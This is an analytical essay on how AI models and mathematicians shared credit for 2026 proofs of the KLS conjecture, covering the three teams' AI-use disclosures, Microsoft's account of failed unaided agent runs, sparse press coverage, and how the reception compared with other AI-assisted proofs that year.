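Bizeul and colleagues begin their paper by writing that the KLS conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", which they attribute to the remarkable progress of recent decades in understanding high-dimensional convex bodies. So their claim is about a problem that people had already brought within reach. By the time they submitted the paper, the available tools included stochastic localization, the third-moment bound and the Song–Zhang criterion, which was three days old.

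In their acknowledgements, they write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in the paper, with the notable exception of suspension, which they suggested themselves. They describe their own role as mostly understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. The paper's title, which begins "Presenting a proof", fits this description.

If suspension was the notable exception, ChatGPT presumably found most of the induction that bounds cumulants of every order. The induction takes up three of the paper's seven sections. ChatGPT may also have found parts of the rewritten proof of the criterion, although the criterion itself came from Song and Zhang.

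The authors' one named idea, suspension, was important, though. Without it, or some other way to extend the cumulant bounds from linear functions to all functions, the geometers' argument would not prove the conjecture.

The acknowledgement is credible partly because it goes against the interests of the three geometers who wrote it. Mathematicians build their reputations on finding proofs, so the three have little to gain by giving a chatbot most of the credit for this one. Zhang, by contrast, was one of the two people whose ideas the Microsoft post describes and worked for a company that sells AI tools. Zhang and the company both benefit from an account in which the researchers and the agents were all essential. That account may still be accurate, but it needs more supporting detail than the geometers' statement does.

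The geometers' very short statement doesn't include the prompts, the number of false starts, or what they asked ChatGPT to do. Asking it to prove the KLS conjecture would set a much harder task than asking it to prove the specific bound that the criterion requires. If the geometers set that bound as the target, they made a strategic choice that their acknowledgement doesn't mention, perhaps because it seemed obvious to them.

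### Who suggested what in the third proof

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan developed their proof through "substantial multi-turn interactions" with several AI models. They single out three of these interactions and separate their own suggestions from what the models added.

| Part of the proof | What the authors suggested | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding polynomials of each degree | Looking for the worst measure and the worst test function together | Helped develop the argument that controls the two highest-order cumulant terms, and helped construct the auxiliary functions for the induction |
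| Handling fields that circulate | Splitting a weighted divergence into a gradient-like part and a correction | Helped develop a curvature estimate that doesn't get worse at higher orders |
| Integrating repeatedly from a constant | Organizing the work through recursive estimates of coefficients | Proposed using the norms of Appell coefficients, and helped prove the formula that connects them to repeated integration |

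Two of the authors' suggestions drew on methods from co-author Balasubramanian's earlier papers. One paper used the Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition that handles the circulating fields, and the other used a recursive strategy for coefficients.

The models did more than fill in routine details. They proposed using Appell coefficients, which shaped the whole argument because differentiating an Appell polynomial gives exactly the previous one in the sequence. Orthogonal polynomials, a more familiar choice for problems of this kind, need not have that property for a general distribution. The models also made a more technical contribution by helping to construct auxiliary functions. Each step of the induction needs a positive, decreasing, concave function that satisfies a certain inequality, and these were found by inverting a quadratic polynomial for degree three and a cubic for every higher degree.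 A model is well suited to this task because anyone can check whether a proposed function works.

The authors' account concerns their November argument, and it tells us little about how they found the quite different October one.

### Which models did they use?

The three accounts don't say exactly which AI models were used. Darth Sahara names no model for Song and Zhang's work, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mention only "several AI models". Bizeul and colleagues name ChatGPT but give no version. That is a serious omission, because ChatGPT gives access to different models and OpenAI replaces them often.

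Li and Zadik set a better standard in their November paper, which reinterprets the proofs in statistical terms. They list four models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). They also identify results they obtained without AI help, including a new information-theoretic proof of the original bound of Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits. Further exchanges with AI models then led them to extend the method to Lee and Vempala's stronger bound.

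Li and Zadik credit AI with another important suggestion. Their method compares noisy data with a reference distribution. They first used a Gaussian, and a model suggested replacing it with what they call the null-posterior law. They report that some of the core ideas in their new reading of the KLS proofs were their own and some came from AI. Readers still can't tell which of the six models made which suggestion, but they can see where the people worked alone.

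### Do the accounts conflict?

Microsoft reports that AI failed to prove the conjecture without people, while the geometers write that the conjecture poses little challenge for AI. Microsoft and the geometers are probably describing different tasks, although their statements sound incompatible.

ChatGPT had a large head start in the geometers' project because the Song–Zhang criterion was already public and the geometers could give it to ChatGPT. Microsoft's unaided agents apparently had to start without it, since Darth Sahara describes them as attempting "the same problem" with a total budget comparable to that of the successful project. Discovering the criterion and then satisfying it is much harder than only satisfying it.

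People also guided the AI in the geometers' project. Three of the world's leading experts on the conjecture chose to work on it, suggested using suspension, and judged whether ChatGPT's arguments were correct. Their success is therefore consistent with Microsoft's claim that agents failed without human guidance.

Events earlier in the year are another reason not to take "little challenge" literally. Letwin had help from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro with the July paper, which reached √log n but not a constant. That doesn't prove the model couldn't do more, since Letwin may never have asked it for the full conjecture. But the quick finish came only after the criterion was public, and the geometers wrote their opening sentence after they had the proof, when a problem usually looks easier.

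The accounts disagree about which idea mattered most. Microsoft considers it to be the recursion, which it credits to people. Bizeul and colleagues call the criterion, which AI helped to find, "the crucial step", and they proved the theorem without the recursion. If they are right, other mathematicians needed the criterion, and the recursion was just one way to finish the proof.

The recursion still matters. It produced the bound in version 1, which showed specialists how powerful the criterion was, and it gave Song and Zhang a full proof of their own. But the geometers' paper weakens the argument that people must have led the work because they supplied the recursion, and whoever supplied the criterion has a stronger claim to having led it.

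### What can the failed runs show?

Darth Sahara reports the failed runs in one sentence, and the only detail there about how Microsoft set them up is that they had a comparable total token budget. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so a token budget roughly measures how much work the model may do. The sentence doesn't give the budget's size, the number of runs, the prompts or the models.

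The number of runs matters a lot. Suppose that an unaided run has a one-in-five chance of proving the conjecture. Three such runs would all fail about half the time, so we would learn very little from three failures. Ten would all fail about one time in nine, and thirty about one time in 800. With enough failures, Microsoft could show that unaided success was rare at this budget, but the plural "attempts" means only that there were at least two.

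Showing that the people made the difference is even harder, because the project with people succeeded only once. If one guided attempt and k unaided ones were all equally likely to be the single success, the guided attempt would be the successful one by luck with probability 1/(k+1). That is one in three if two unaided runs failed, and 19 would have to fail to bring it down to one in 20. Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Microsoft wouldn't have published a post about KLS if the guided attempt had failed too.

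The token budget is also ambiguous. Each unaided run may have had as many tokens as the whole guided project, which would have given the agents a reasonable chance to follow a long argument to its end, or ten runs may have shared that total, leaving each with only a tenth of it. Even with equal tokens, the guided project had more resources, because two researchers also spent time on it. That difference is acceptable in a test of whether people add something that more computing doesn't. But part of what Song and Zhang added was selection, and a second model acting as a judge might have done some of that with fewer resources. It is unknown whether Microsoft's unaided agents had such a judge.

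The timing of the unaided runs could bias the result in either direction. If they came before the proof, their dead ends may have helped Song and Zhang decide where to look in the guided project. If they came afterwards, whoever wrote the prompts already knew the answer and might have given hints without meaning to. Agents run after 1 October with web access could also have found version 1 on arXiv.

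Still, the failures are evidence that not just anyone could have gotten a proof by typing the conjecture into the same system. We can't tell from them which human contribution was missing, or whether a better prompt or a newer model would have made up for it.

### How to make the comparison fair

A fair test would compare runs with and without human guidance, using the same models, tools and papers and giving each run the full budget. Specialists would mark the resulting proofs without knowing which runs had been guided. The test would also need several guided attempts by different people, so that one success didn't decide the result.

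The most informative change would be to vary how much the agents know at the start. Some would get only the literature up to September 2026, others would also get the criterion, and a third group would get the suggestion to use suspension as well. If agents with the criterion alone finished the proof, the geometers' remark about "little challenge" would look accurate, at least for the last stage. If they also needed the suggestion, the geometers' contribution would look larger than it sounds in their acknowledgement.

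The proofs are now public and will enter the training data, so researchers will soon be unable to run this test properly with the newest models. They would have to use models trained before October, without web access, or repeat the experiment on other open problems. Using other problems would also show whether KLS was a typical case.

### Human-led or AI-led?

The case for calling the result human-led is that people gave direction at every stage we know about. Song and Zhang decided which of the agents' ideas to pursue, and by Microsoft's account they also found the recursion and controlled its errors. The geometers supplied suspension, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan supplied the opening strategy in each of the three interactions they describe. All of them relied on earlier theorems, most of which people had proved without AI. No team has published a proof of KLS that a model found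 without people. OpenAI's October release apparently doesn't contain one either, though KLS may not have been among the problems the company gave its model.

The case for calling the work AI-led is that AI contributed key ideas to all three proofs. ChatGPT came up with most of the ideas in the geometers' paper, which gives the shortest proof and the easiest to follow. AI also helped find the criterion that two of the proofs depend on, and it proposed the Appell coefficients central to the third. The people often acted like a doctoral student's supervisor, choosing the problem, suggesting a direction and checking the result, and mathematicians don't normally give the supervisor the main credit for the student's theorem.

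Every published proof involved both AI and people, so asking whose contribution was indispensable doesn't decide between the two cases. "Led" is also ambiguous here, since one person can direct a project while someone else has most of the ideas.

The answer differs from paper to paper. The geometers' proof is AI-led by their own account, with one essential idea from people. The third proof seems to be human-led in its strategy, with AI doing a large share of the technical work and making at least one major choice. Song and Zhang's proof is human-led if Microsoft's account is right, but that depends heavily on who came up with the criterion. If an agent proposed it more or less complete, AI had the most influential new idea in the episode, and "human-led" would be misleading even for Microsoft's own proof. The agents' logs would probably settle this, because they should contain the criterion's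 first appearance and whatever Song or Zhang typed just before it.

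## How did the press report it?

The press hardly reported it. News searches in English, Russian and Chinese for October and November 2026 turn up one article about the KLS proof and one partial repost of the announcement, but no original reporting. The article, which Darth Sahara wrote for iXBT on 22 October, is a rewrite of Microsoft's post with no interviews. Outlets in other languages may have covered the proof, and so may blogs and forums, which news searches often miss. But if a large news agency had run the story, copies would be easy to find.

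### From the preprints to the announcement

No news report seems to have appeared before Microsoft's post of 21 October, although two teams had submitted full proofs on 4 October. The arXiv listing for the geometers' paper contained a hint of a good story. In the comments field, where mathematicians usually give only the page count, Bizeul and colleagues note that the paper "contains a paragraph describing AI use". These three leading experts on the conjecture gave a chatbot most of the credit for their proof, but apparently no news outlet mentioned this in October or November.

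Darth Sahara's item went up about 25 hours after Microsoft's post. The next day a user called BenLurkin reposted the first three paragraphs of Zhang's text in the general chat section of Free Republic, an American conservative forum, with a link to the rest. BenLurkin added "ai" as a keyword, but the excerpt doesn't mention AI or the other two teams. Anyone who read only the repost would have learned that two researchers had proved the conjecture, but not how they did it. The thread seems to have drawn no replies, and the iXBT item one comment.

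A few web searches found no discussion of the KLS proof on mathematicians' blogs or forums, though such searches can easily miss a forum thread. Specialists were certainly paying attention, but they did so in papers.

In Quanta Magazine's weekly column of 9 October, Konstantin Kakaes wrote about OpenAI's release, which mathematicians expected to spend months or years assessing. Microsoft hadn't announced anything yet, but Kakaes may have written about KLS in a later column.

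### Why so little?

High-dimensional geometry can get good press coverage. After Yuansi Chen brought the KLS bound below every power of n, Quanta Magazine ran a feature, *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021). Klartag told the magazine that Jean Bourgain "would have dreamt" of a result this strong. In 2026 Scientific American reported on a conjecture by Michel Talagrand about finding simple convex shapes in spaces of very many dimensions. Talagrand, who had once offered $2,000 to anyone who could settle it and a related question, told the magazine that it had been "just a shot in the dark".

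Both articles centred on a person and took time to produce. Chen posted the partial result in November 2020, and the feature came out more than three months later, on 1 March 2021. With the same delay, a feature on the October proofs would appear in January 2027 at the earliest. So the lack of one by the end of November is weak evidence of how important science editors think the theorem is.

The 2021 feature may also have left later reporters little to tell a general reader. It was mainly about Bourgain's slicing problem, and it described Chen's result, fairly, as a strict limit on how strange high-dimensional shapes can be "for all practical purposes". The step from a very slowly growing bound to a constant matters a great deal to geometers but is hard to make exciting to anyone else.

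Competition probably mattered more, because a company blog post about flat and curved cuts was less likely to attract coverage than OpenAI's results. The two full proofs came two days before OpenAI's release, and Microsoft's post came less than a week before another batch of OpenAI results. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese article from 27 October about that later batch, leads with three breakthroughs announced at once. It then turns to the Chinese mathematician Wang Hong, who had become famous in 2025 for proving a three-dimensional case of a problem that OpenAI's model had now settled in every dimension.

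Microsoft's timing can't have helped it get press coverage. By 21 October the theorem was 17 days old and had three proofs, so an editor who checked would have found that the result wasn't new and that other researchers had also proved it.

### The iXBT article

Darth Sahara's Russian headline begins with AI, which "helped prove" a 31-year-old conjecture in multidimensional geometry, and ends with "Microsoft researchers solved the KLS problem". The conjecture's age comes from the title of Zhang's post, *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, but Microsoft left AI out of that title.

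"Helped" is a sensible verb for Song and Zhang's proof, at least on Microsoft's account of it. The subheading is worded less carefully. In it, AI went through more than 100 approaches before a solution was found, whereas in the article's first paragraph Song and Zhang explored more than 100 options using AI agents. Someone who reads only the top of the page will picture a machine trying one approach after another until one works. The fourth paragraph corrects this by describing how the researchers steered the agents.

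The explanation of the conjecture is good for a seven-paragraph news item. Darth Sahara asks the reader to imagine dividing a many-dimensional body with a flat surface or a more complicated one, and stresses that the number of dimensions must not affect the comparison between the two. This is correct and easier to picture than Zhang's opening, which is about probability distributions.

Darth Sahara compares the "efficiency" of cuts without explaining what makes a cut good, and mentions neither surface area nor the size of the parts. Without that, it is hard to tell what the conjecture is about. The Russian word used for the bound, *граница*, is also the ordinary word for a border, so in a paragraph about surfaces that divide a body, some readers will take it to mean the edge of the body.

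The article lists one source, Microsoft. Darth Sahara doesn't quote Song, Zhang or any outside mathematician. Finding someone to ask would have been easy, since Klartag had talked to the press about the problem in 2021 and had just published a proof of it. The article also doesn't link to either team's paper, so readers who want the mathematics have to go through Microsoft's post.

Attribution is also uneven. Darth Sahara credits Microsoft with the judgement that combining AI and human intuition was decisive. But it gives no source for the paragraph in which the researchers make the key mathematical step, or for the sentence about the failed attempts without people, so a company's claims about its own work read as established facts.

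The table compares the main points of the article with what is known from the papers and from Microsoft.

| Subject | In the iXBT article | On the record |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the proof | None given | Two full proofs on 4 October, 18 days before the article |
| Song and Zhang | Both at Microsoft Research | Only Zhang is known to work there |
| Best earlier bound | A July result that grows slowly with the dimension | Correct; this is Letwin's bound |
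| First version of the proof | A bound with the iterated logarithm | Correct; Song and Zhang submitted it on 1 October |
| Key step | The recursion, which people found | The geometers call the criterion the crucial step and do without the recursion |
| Other proofs | Independent and parallel, no names | Two other teams, one of which used Song and Zhang's criterion |
| Lean | A formalization gives extra support | No public code or exact statement is known |
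| Publication status | Not mentioned | All three papers were preprints |
| Consequences | Results that assumed KLS no longer need the assumption | Correct, though most of the gain for algorithms dates from 2022 |

Most of the article is accurate, and in places it is more informative than the top of Microsoft's own post, which leaves out the intermediate version with the iterated logarithm. Its point about results that assumed KLS is also useful, and many science reporters would have skipped it.

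The weakest part is the single sentence on the other proofs, which Darth Sahara mentions only as further support for Microsoft's result, alongside the Lean formalization. Darth Sahara doesn't name Bizeul, Klartag, Lehec, Balasubramanian or Kasiviswanathan, so a Russian reader has no way to look up the shortest proof or the one with an explicit constant.

Leaving them out also affects the article's conclusion. Darth Sahara ends by presenting the KLS proof as an example of how AI can take part in real discoveries by helping scientists search through many options, even if it doesn't solve a problem from start to finish. That fits Microsoft's account but fits the geometers' much less well, so one of the unnamed teams was the best available counterexample.

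### iXBT's headlines on other results

iXBT covered several other AI results that autumn, and its headlines range from flat assertion to open doubt. The boldest is on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Jin (2026), in *Новая модель OpenAI решила одну из семи задач тысячелетия*, announced on 9 September that OpenAI's new model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and used the subheading for large numbers: about 10,000 agents, almost 3 million messages and 130 billion tokens. Only in the body does the reader learn that nobody had yet checked the result independently and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, hadn't recognized it.

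Darth Sahara wrote the other three. The first, *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (Darth Sahara, 2026), was published on 8 November and is about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. The headline again credits AI with the solution, but it also mentions that Lean had accepted the result, and the subheading adds that academic review was still going on. In the body, Darth Sahara writes that experts still have to compare the formal version with the original problem. The same caution would have been useful in the KLS article 17 days earlier, which describes Lean simply as a system for checking proofs very rigorously.

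On 21 November, Darth Sahara (2026) reported two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one with AI and one without, under a headline that did not claim either had succeeded, *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день*. The first was by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude. The second was a manuscript by Alessandro Masullo on a more general form of the hypothesis, which Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, made public. Within eight hours, mathematicians had told Vakil about errors in the manuscript, some of which they found with the help of AI models. A day before Darth Sahara's article, iXBT's headline was that a mathematician "said" they had proved the hypothesis with Claude. Calling both "attempts" was prudent on the day, but it did not distinguish Alpöge's proof, which held up, from Masullo's manuscript, which had known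 errors.

On 28 November, Darth Sahara (2026) posed its headline as a question, *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* ("Has AI solved the problem of quantum gravity?"). A Stanford physicist had spent months working with GPT-6 Astra on a proposed quantum theory of gravity. The subheading is about the interest of OpenAI's executives, but the body describes the objections at length. One critic argued that the paper's proof that a certain space is finite relies on an assumption equivalent to that conclusion. A group of Claude agents then compared the paper with a list of 21 open questions and judged that it solved one minor question and avoided seven others.

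| Date | Result | Who solves it in the headline | Checking in the headline | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Navier–Stokes | An OpenAI model | No | No |
| 22 October | KLS | Microsoft researchers, with help from AI | No | No |
| 8 November | Aaronson–Ambainis | AI | Yes, in Lean | No |
| 21 November | Riemann hypothesis | Nobody; two attempts | No | No |
| 28 November | Quantum gravity | AI, as a question | No | Yes |

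Of the five results, KLS is the only one for which iXBT's headline plainly presents people as the solvers and AI as the helper. The site's headlines seem to follow the framing of whoever supplied the news rather than its own assessment of the evidence. OpenAI presented Navier–Stokes as the work of its agents, and Microsoft presented KLS as a collaboration in which people made the decisive step. Vakil had said openly that Masullo's manuscript still needed checking.

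The wording of the coverage did not match the strength of the evidence. Jin wrote that OpenAI's model had solved Navier–Stokes before any outsider had confirmed it. Two other teams had already proved the KLS theorem when Darth Sahara wrote about it, which is better support than most new results get, but Sahara mentioned this only in part of one sentence near the end. Still, five headlines on stories by two writers are too few to show an editorial policy, and an editor may have written some of them.

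## How did its reception compare with that of other AI-assisted proofs of 2026?

Mathematicians argued publicly about several of the year's AI-assisted proofs, but apparently not about the KLS proof. In the other cases, they objected that the papers were unreadable, that companies released too much at once, or that the wrong people got the credit. The KLS proof could easily have led to a dispute over credit too.

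### Two warm receptions in May

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in mid-May 2026 that an internal model had disproved this. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the company gave several mathematicians early access to the result and published their reactions. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that was exciting in itself, not just as a sign of things to come. OpenAI chose whom to ask, so these comments aren't a fair sample of opinion, but they gave the public experts' judgements early.

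AI played a much smaller part in the proof of Michel Talagrand's convexity conjecture, also in May. Talagrand conjectured that one can build a simple convex shape around many of the points in a high-dimensional set, by a procedure that gets no more complicated as the dimension grows. Antoine Song of Caltech (not the Zhao Song of the KLS paper) turned this into a question about random points. He still needed one proposition, which he and a student, Dongming Hua, got ChatGPT to prove. They then preferred a more general proof by Stefan Tudose of Princeton, according to Scientific American's *‘Sensational’ proof topples decades-old geometry problem*, and found older publications with ideas very similar to ChatGPT's. Tudose thought AI hadn't changed much. Talagrand, who hadn't believed his own conjecture, called the proof the most extraordinary result of his life.

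Of the year's results, this one is the most similar to KLS. Both conjectures date from 1995 and concern convexity in many dimensions, and in both cases specialists turned to ChatGPT after a person or team had found a promising approach. Unlike the specialists in the other case, the three KLS geometers kept most of what ChatGPT gave them.

### Bad writing and disputed credit

The first complaint about writing came in August. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a tweet that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can label its points with triplets of complex numbers in a way that fits together from one region to the next. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. Alpöge had written the nearly 100-page paper with Anthropic's model Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check",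 and Alpöge agreed. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined the argument and did enough of the computations to be personally convinced.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September led to a dispute over credit instead. The company's mathematicians had directed 10,000 agents, which found a singularity, a point where the equations for a moving fluid break down. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that this took 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if all the agents ran throughout. But the agents relied on a long programme of human research, and Awan asks what should count as an AI discovery in such cases.

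The same question applies to KLS, where the tools took 30 years to build. But in that case, some of the people who built the tools also finished one of the proofs.

### What OpenAI released on 6 October

On 21 September, OpenAI reported in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. Fifteen days later, OpenAI put 722 papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

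Quanta Magazine counted 377 claimed proofs, while Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), gave the number of problems as 372. Most of the results took little human effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that they came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

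OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions from some 4,000 attempts, a success rate of about 6%. Leech and colleagues count all 372 as successes and get 9%. This is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they still find it extremely impressive. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples.

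Several of the papers would have been major news by themselves. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, six weeks before Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Another proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimization problems. A third settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers by showing that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new papers from the same release, so an error in either would leave a gap.

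OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI said it had formally verified about 42% of the release, a share that was still rising that week, but people had yet to confirm that the formal statements matched the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* repeats the company's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

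Many readers couldn't get far enough to look for errors. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper on three-dimensional tiles but thought it was needlessly hard to read and nowhere near publishable. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in that field were too sketchy to count as proofs that a person could verify. Dafermos couldn't point to a specific mistake because the papers were too vague to contain one.

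*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the news of the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture and included text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz called the paper so "horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. Moshkovitz then asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. The paper comes with a Lean proof, so mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain it.

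Other objections were about how OpenAI had published its results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments, Henry Wilton objected that the papers had no named authors and that the company hadn't submitted them to journals. Wilton also wanted to know how OpenAI chose the problems and how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 attempts gives a rough idea of the failure rate, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. An algebraic topologist wrote to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to either check everything or concede that all the conjectures were proved, and compared this to the political tactic of "flooding the zone".

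### The boycott call and its critics

The strongest response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, which had formed weeks earlier to protect the subject from AI companies. When it introduced itself in September, it asked members to promise publicly not to work for such companies and not to publish AI-generated text (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). A third promise, to avoid AI in core mathematical work, was optional.

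The day after the release, the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, calls the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The association had over 800 members that week, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had made the optional third promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

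The association and OpenAI disagree about what OpenAI's independent advisory group wanted. The association points out that the group first advised AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it drew on the group's recommendations about how to release results. Both can be true, since a group may oppose the tests and still advise on what to do with any resulting proofs.

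Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published Moshkovitz's messages, called the association's position untenable. He argued that anyone may solve open problems, even a hated corporation, and that the association had shown how a halt would help mathematicians' careers but not how it would help the public. He also thought a halt would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had similar models. But he wanted mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

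Other mathematicians were excited. Jeremy Avigad, who directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, thought the release clearly included major advances. Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeta function "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, reported coming across several percolation problems he had failed to solve decades before, and wrote that arguably no event in the history of mathematics had been more dramatic.

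Litt, who had praised the unit distance result in May, was more cautious about the October papers and suggested treating them as something like raw data.

### What changed in late October and November

OpenAI soon adopted much the same view as Litt. On 26 October it announced three more results, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the assumption that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI now treated its proofs as raw research data for outside scientists to verify and explain, and sought no authorship.

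The model had produced the refutation on 16 October and a Lean version the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to lead an outside team with Ryan Williams of MIT. They asked OpenAI to publish all the raw data and pay for a conference on the consequences, and OpenAI accepted. This arrangement gave the specialists most affected by the result some control over what happened next, which they did not have on 6 October.

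Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, was even less readable than the six-sphere paper. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and released no conventional paper, only some 17 million lines of Lean. Yet mathematicians accepted the theorem quickly. Within a day, two organizations behind Lean and its library vouched for the statement and the proof, after independent checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others.

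Most of the remaining doubt was about understanding the proof. In an NPR report, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand it.

| Result | Who announced it | What people contributed | How it was released | Who checked it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | OpenAI | Little to the proof itself | Announcement with experts' comments | Mathematicians had early access | Warm |
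| Talagrand's conjecture, May | Three mathematicians | Nearly everything | Ordinary paper | No formal check reported | Warm |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI | Earlier research; direction of the agents | Company announcement | No outsider at first | Dispute over credit |
| OpenAI's collection, 6 October | OpenAI | Mostly one prompt per result | 722 papers at once | Lean, for about 42% | Awe, frustration, boycott call |
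| KLS, October | The authors, then Microsoft | Choice of approaches; some key ideas | Preprints, then a blog post | Specialists, through new proofs | Citations; no known dispute |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | OpenAI | Little to the proof itself | Proof and Lean code as raw data | Lean, then an outside team | Cooperation, with conditions |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Six weeks' work with Claude | Lean code, no ordinary paper | Lean organizations and others | Confidence, little understanding |

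### Did KLS follow the mathematicians' own rules?

Before any of the October results, mathematicians had set out their expectations in the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics. More than 2,100 of them signed it, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the declaration's recommendations to researchers, which include disclosing tools, giving proper attribution, taking responsibility for correctness and affirming that authorship is human.

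The KLS papers comply fairly well with these rules. All three have human authors, and all three teams' use of AI is public, though Song and Zhang's is described in Microsoft's post and not in the abstract. The geometers, Bizeul and colleagues, disclosed more than most authors would by crediting ChatGPT with most of their proof, but a reader may wonder what authorship means in such a paper.

According to The Next Web, signatories also complained that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before mathematicians have time to assess them. Zhang announced the proof in a blog post, but by then the preprint had been available to specialists for more than two weeks, and they had written two other proofs.

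The Association for Human Mathematics sets a stricter standard, which some of the KLS authors would not meet. Zhang couldn't join without leaving Microsoft, assuming the association counts it as an AI company, and the geometers couldn't make the optional third promise. But the association seems not to have objected to KLS. Its public statements page, *Statements* (2026), contains only the one about OpenAI. Either its members cared more about how OpenAI behaved than about the use of AI itself, or they hadn't noticed KLS.

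### Why was there less dispute?

Named authors probably helped a little, because they can answer questions and accept blame, as Alpöge did over the six-sphere paper. But Alpöge's name didn't prevent the criticism. And although OpenAI sought no authorship for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people who had proposed the hypothesis still cooperated with the company. So the lack of names on the October papers can't be the main reason they caused so much anger.

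The number of papers explains more of the difference in reception. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 722, reading them all would take almost 28 years. The few people who could judge the work in a given field suddenly had a dozen or more papers to assess, whereas convex geometers had one theorem, KLS, and three papers by the end of the month. But releasing one result at a time doesn't prevent arguments about credit, as Navier–Stokes showed.

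The KLS proof probably drew no complaints about readability because specialists rewrote it quickly. Experts were already struggling with the six-sphere paper when Engel's note appeared, but the geometers' short version of the KLS proof came out alongside the long one, so nobody had to rely on the long paper alone. The geometers also wrote their version for people to read. Luke Sernau and collaborators shortened the Riemann proof far more, from 17 million lines to about 76,000, but it is still computer code, and at 50 lines to a page it would fill some 1,500 pages. Readable explanations of it were only starting to appear in late November.

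Rewriting the proof also gave the specialists a share of the credit for the KLS theorem. Having just published their own proof, they had less reason to resent Microsoft's. The outside team for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is in a similar position, since it will explain the proof that the model found.

The KLS proof may also have caused little dispute because few people were paying attention. Talagrand's conjecture got a feature article and only praise, so attention alone doesn't cause disputes. But KLS involved a near-tie between two teams, a company announcement that played down one of them, and three leading experts who wrote that the problem posed little challenge for AI. Reporters and bloggers could have made a controversy out of any of these. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, almost at the same time, that two classes of algebraic computation called VP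 and VNP differ. VentureBeat promptly described a head-to-head race between rival labs, but no reporter seems to have described the near-tie over KLS as a race.

OpenAI's collection came out two days after the full KLS proofs, giving anyone who wanted to object to AI in mathematics a much larger target.

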